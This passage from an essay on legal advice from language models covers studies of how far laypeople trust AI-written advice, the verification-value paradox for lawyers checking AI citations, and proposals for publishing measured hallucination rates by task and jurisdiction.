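In the first experiment, 100 people rated from 1 to 9 how willing they would be to act on legal advice. Half of them knew whether a lawyer or a language model had written each piece. The other half did not, and they were significantly more willing to act on the language model's advice than on the lawyer's. A second experiment with 78 people, again with the source hidden, produced the same result. In the third, 110 people tried to identify the source and did better than chance.

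Dijkstra's experiments suggested that people trust advice more when they believe a computer produced it. In this study, the source was hidden, so the preference probably came from the text itself. The third experiment makes this explanation less certain, because some people in the first two may have recognised the model's style and trusted the text for that reason.

The experiments measured stated willingness to act, which does not show that people would act or could tell good advice from bad. In one of the problems, for example, a neighbour's builder seems about to demolish a house without permission. The lawyer cites the general requirement for planning permission, while the model cites a provision on conservation areas, although the description doesn't mention a conservation area. A reader might look up the Act, find that it exists and stop there, but the fourth check, whether the source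 fits the case, would raise a doubt.

Many people may not even look up the Act. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines Reddit users' accounts of using AI for legal advice and finds that most do not mention checking the advice before acting, though some may have checked without saying so. A minority compared answers from several models or asked other users for their opinion. Agreement between two chatbots is weak confirmation, since both may repeat the same outdated rule.

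### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that checking AI's work often takes lawyers as much time as the AI saves, so its net value is often negligible. He reasons that lawyers have to verify more by hand as they give more work to AI, because language models have no reliable connection to the facts, users can't see how the models reach an answer, and lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court.

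Yuvaraj presents this as a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). A legal practitioner objects in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that the paper offers no solid new evidence, and that lawyers can use AI for the parts of a file where it helps. The second objection is stronger because some tasks take much more work to check than others.

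The measured time savings make a rough test possible. Let *T* be the time a task takes without AI, *s* the share of it that the tool saves, *n* the number of citations, and *c* the extra minutes needed to check each one fully. Then

net time saved = sT − nc

Suppose, for illustration, that a memo takes two hours without AI and that each citation takes five extra minutes to check. The largest saving in the student trial, 37%, would be 44 minutes, and checking nine citations would use all of it. The smallest, 12%, would be 14 minutes, which checking three citations would use up. The five minutes exclude checks the students already made, which are included in their recorded times, and reading that a lawyer would have done without AI.

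In the student trials, people finished sooner with AI when they could choose how much to check, but the 11 remaining hallucinations show that some checked too little, so the trials don't refute the paradox. Legal Cheek's *Hallucinations top lawyers' AI worry list, research finds* (2026) reports a survey of 543 British legal professionals in which 94% used AI for legal work and 83% worried about lawyers relying on false information from it. AI's popularity doesn't refute the paradox either, since lawyers may find AI worthwhile partly because they skip checks. Liu and colleagues cite several court cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time for skipping them.

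The Los Angeles study is better evidence against a general version of the paradox, because the assistant made law students both faster and more accurate. Worledge and colleagues say it may be the first study of people working with AI on a legal task to find meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy. The result fits Fok and Weld's argument that help saves effort only when checking an answer takes less work than producing it. Checking is quicker when a link leads to the page with a debtor's last payment than when it leads to a 40-page ruling.

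The paradox is more convincing for open-ended research by experts. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, a co-author of the Schwarcz trial writes that correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers. Automated checkers could reduce the work of verification, but Yuvaraj doubts this, according to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, because they may share the weaknesses of the tools they check. That seems too pessimistic for the first check, a database search, but reasonable for the other three. A direct test of the paradox would require both groups to verify every citation fully, and would compare their total times.

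### Measured error rates instead of checklists

Lawyers could save time more safely if they knew which parts of an answer were likely to be wrong. A 2024 American Bar Association ethics opinion allows less checking when earlier tests give a lawyer good reason to rely on a tool for a particular task. But Williams argues that lawyers don't have the evidence they need, which includes how often a tool fails at each task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Existing studies measure only how often tools fail, and they cover only a few tools at one point in time.

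In its place, Williams finds, the New York courts and bar associations rely on procedures such as training, checklists and signed statements that a review took place. A model rule in force since June 2026, which individual judges may adopt, requires people who file documents to review AI-assisted text carefully and ensure that it contains no invented sources. The rule doesn't specify how much checking is enough. In a Mississippi case from the same month, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification. Records of these procedures show what people were supposed to do, and sometimes what they did, but not whether the procedures worked.

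Williams proposes that computer scientists and lawyers build shared tests for separate legal tasks. They would repeat the tests whenever a tool or the law changes, and publish the results with the tool's version and the type of document. Legal aid offices could run the same tests on their own confidential files. The proposal follows the example of electronic discovery, where software searches large collections for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Courts have accepted that software for over a decade because experts can check a sample and calculate how much the software missed.

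The comparison is limited, as Williams acknowledges, because a collection of documents has a fixed size, while each generated answer is unique. Marta's lawyer couldn't tell from even a reliable average whether the ruling on the screen fits her case, but could use the average to decide which of the four checks deserves the most time.

The figures would also have to come from the right jurisdiction. In a study described on LLRX, language models given the same legal scenarios for different cities had hallucination rates of 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney, and 100% for one local Australian tenancy law. Marta's lawyer would need results for her country's benefit law, and a small country may not have the money or enough decided cases to produce them.
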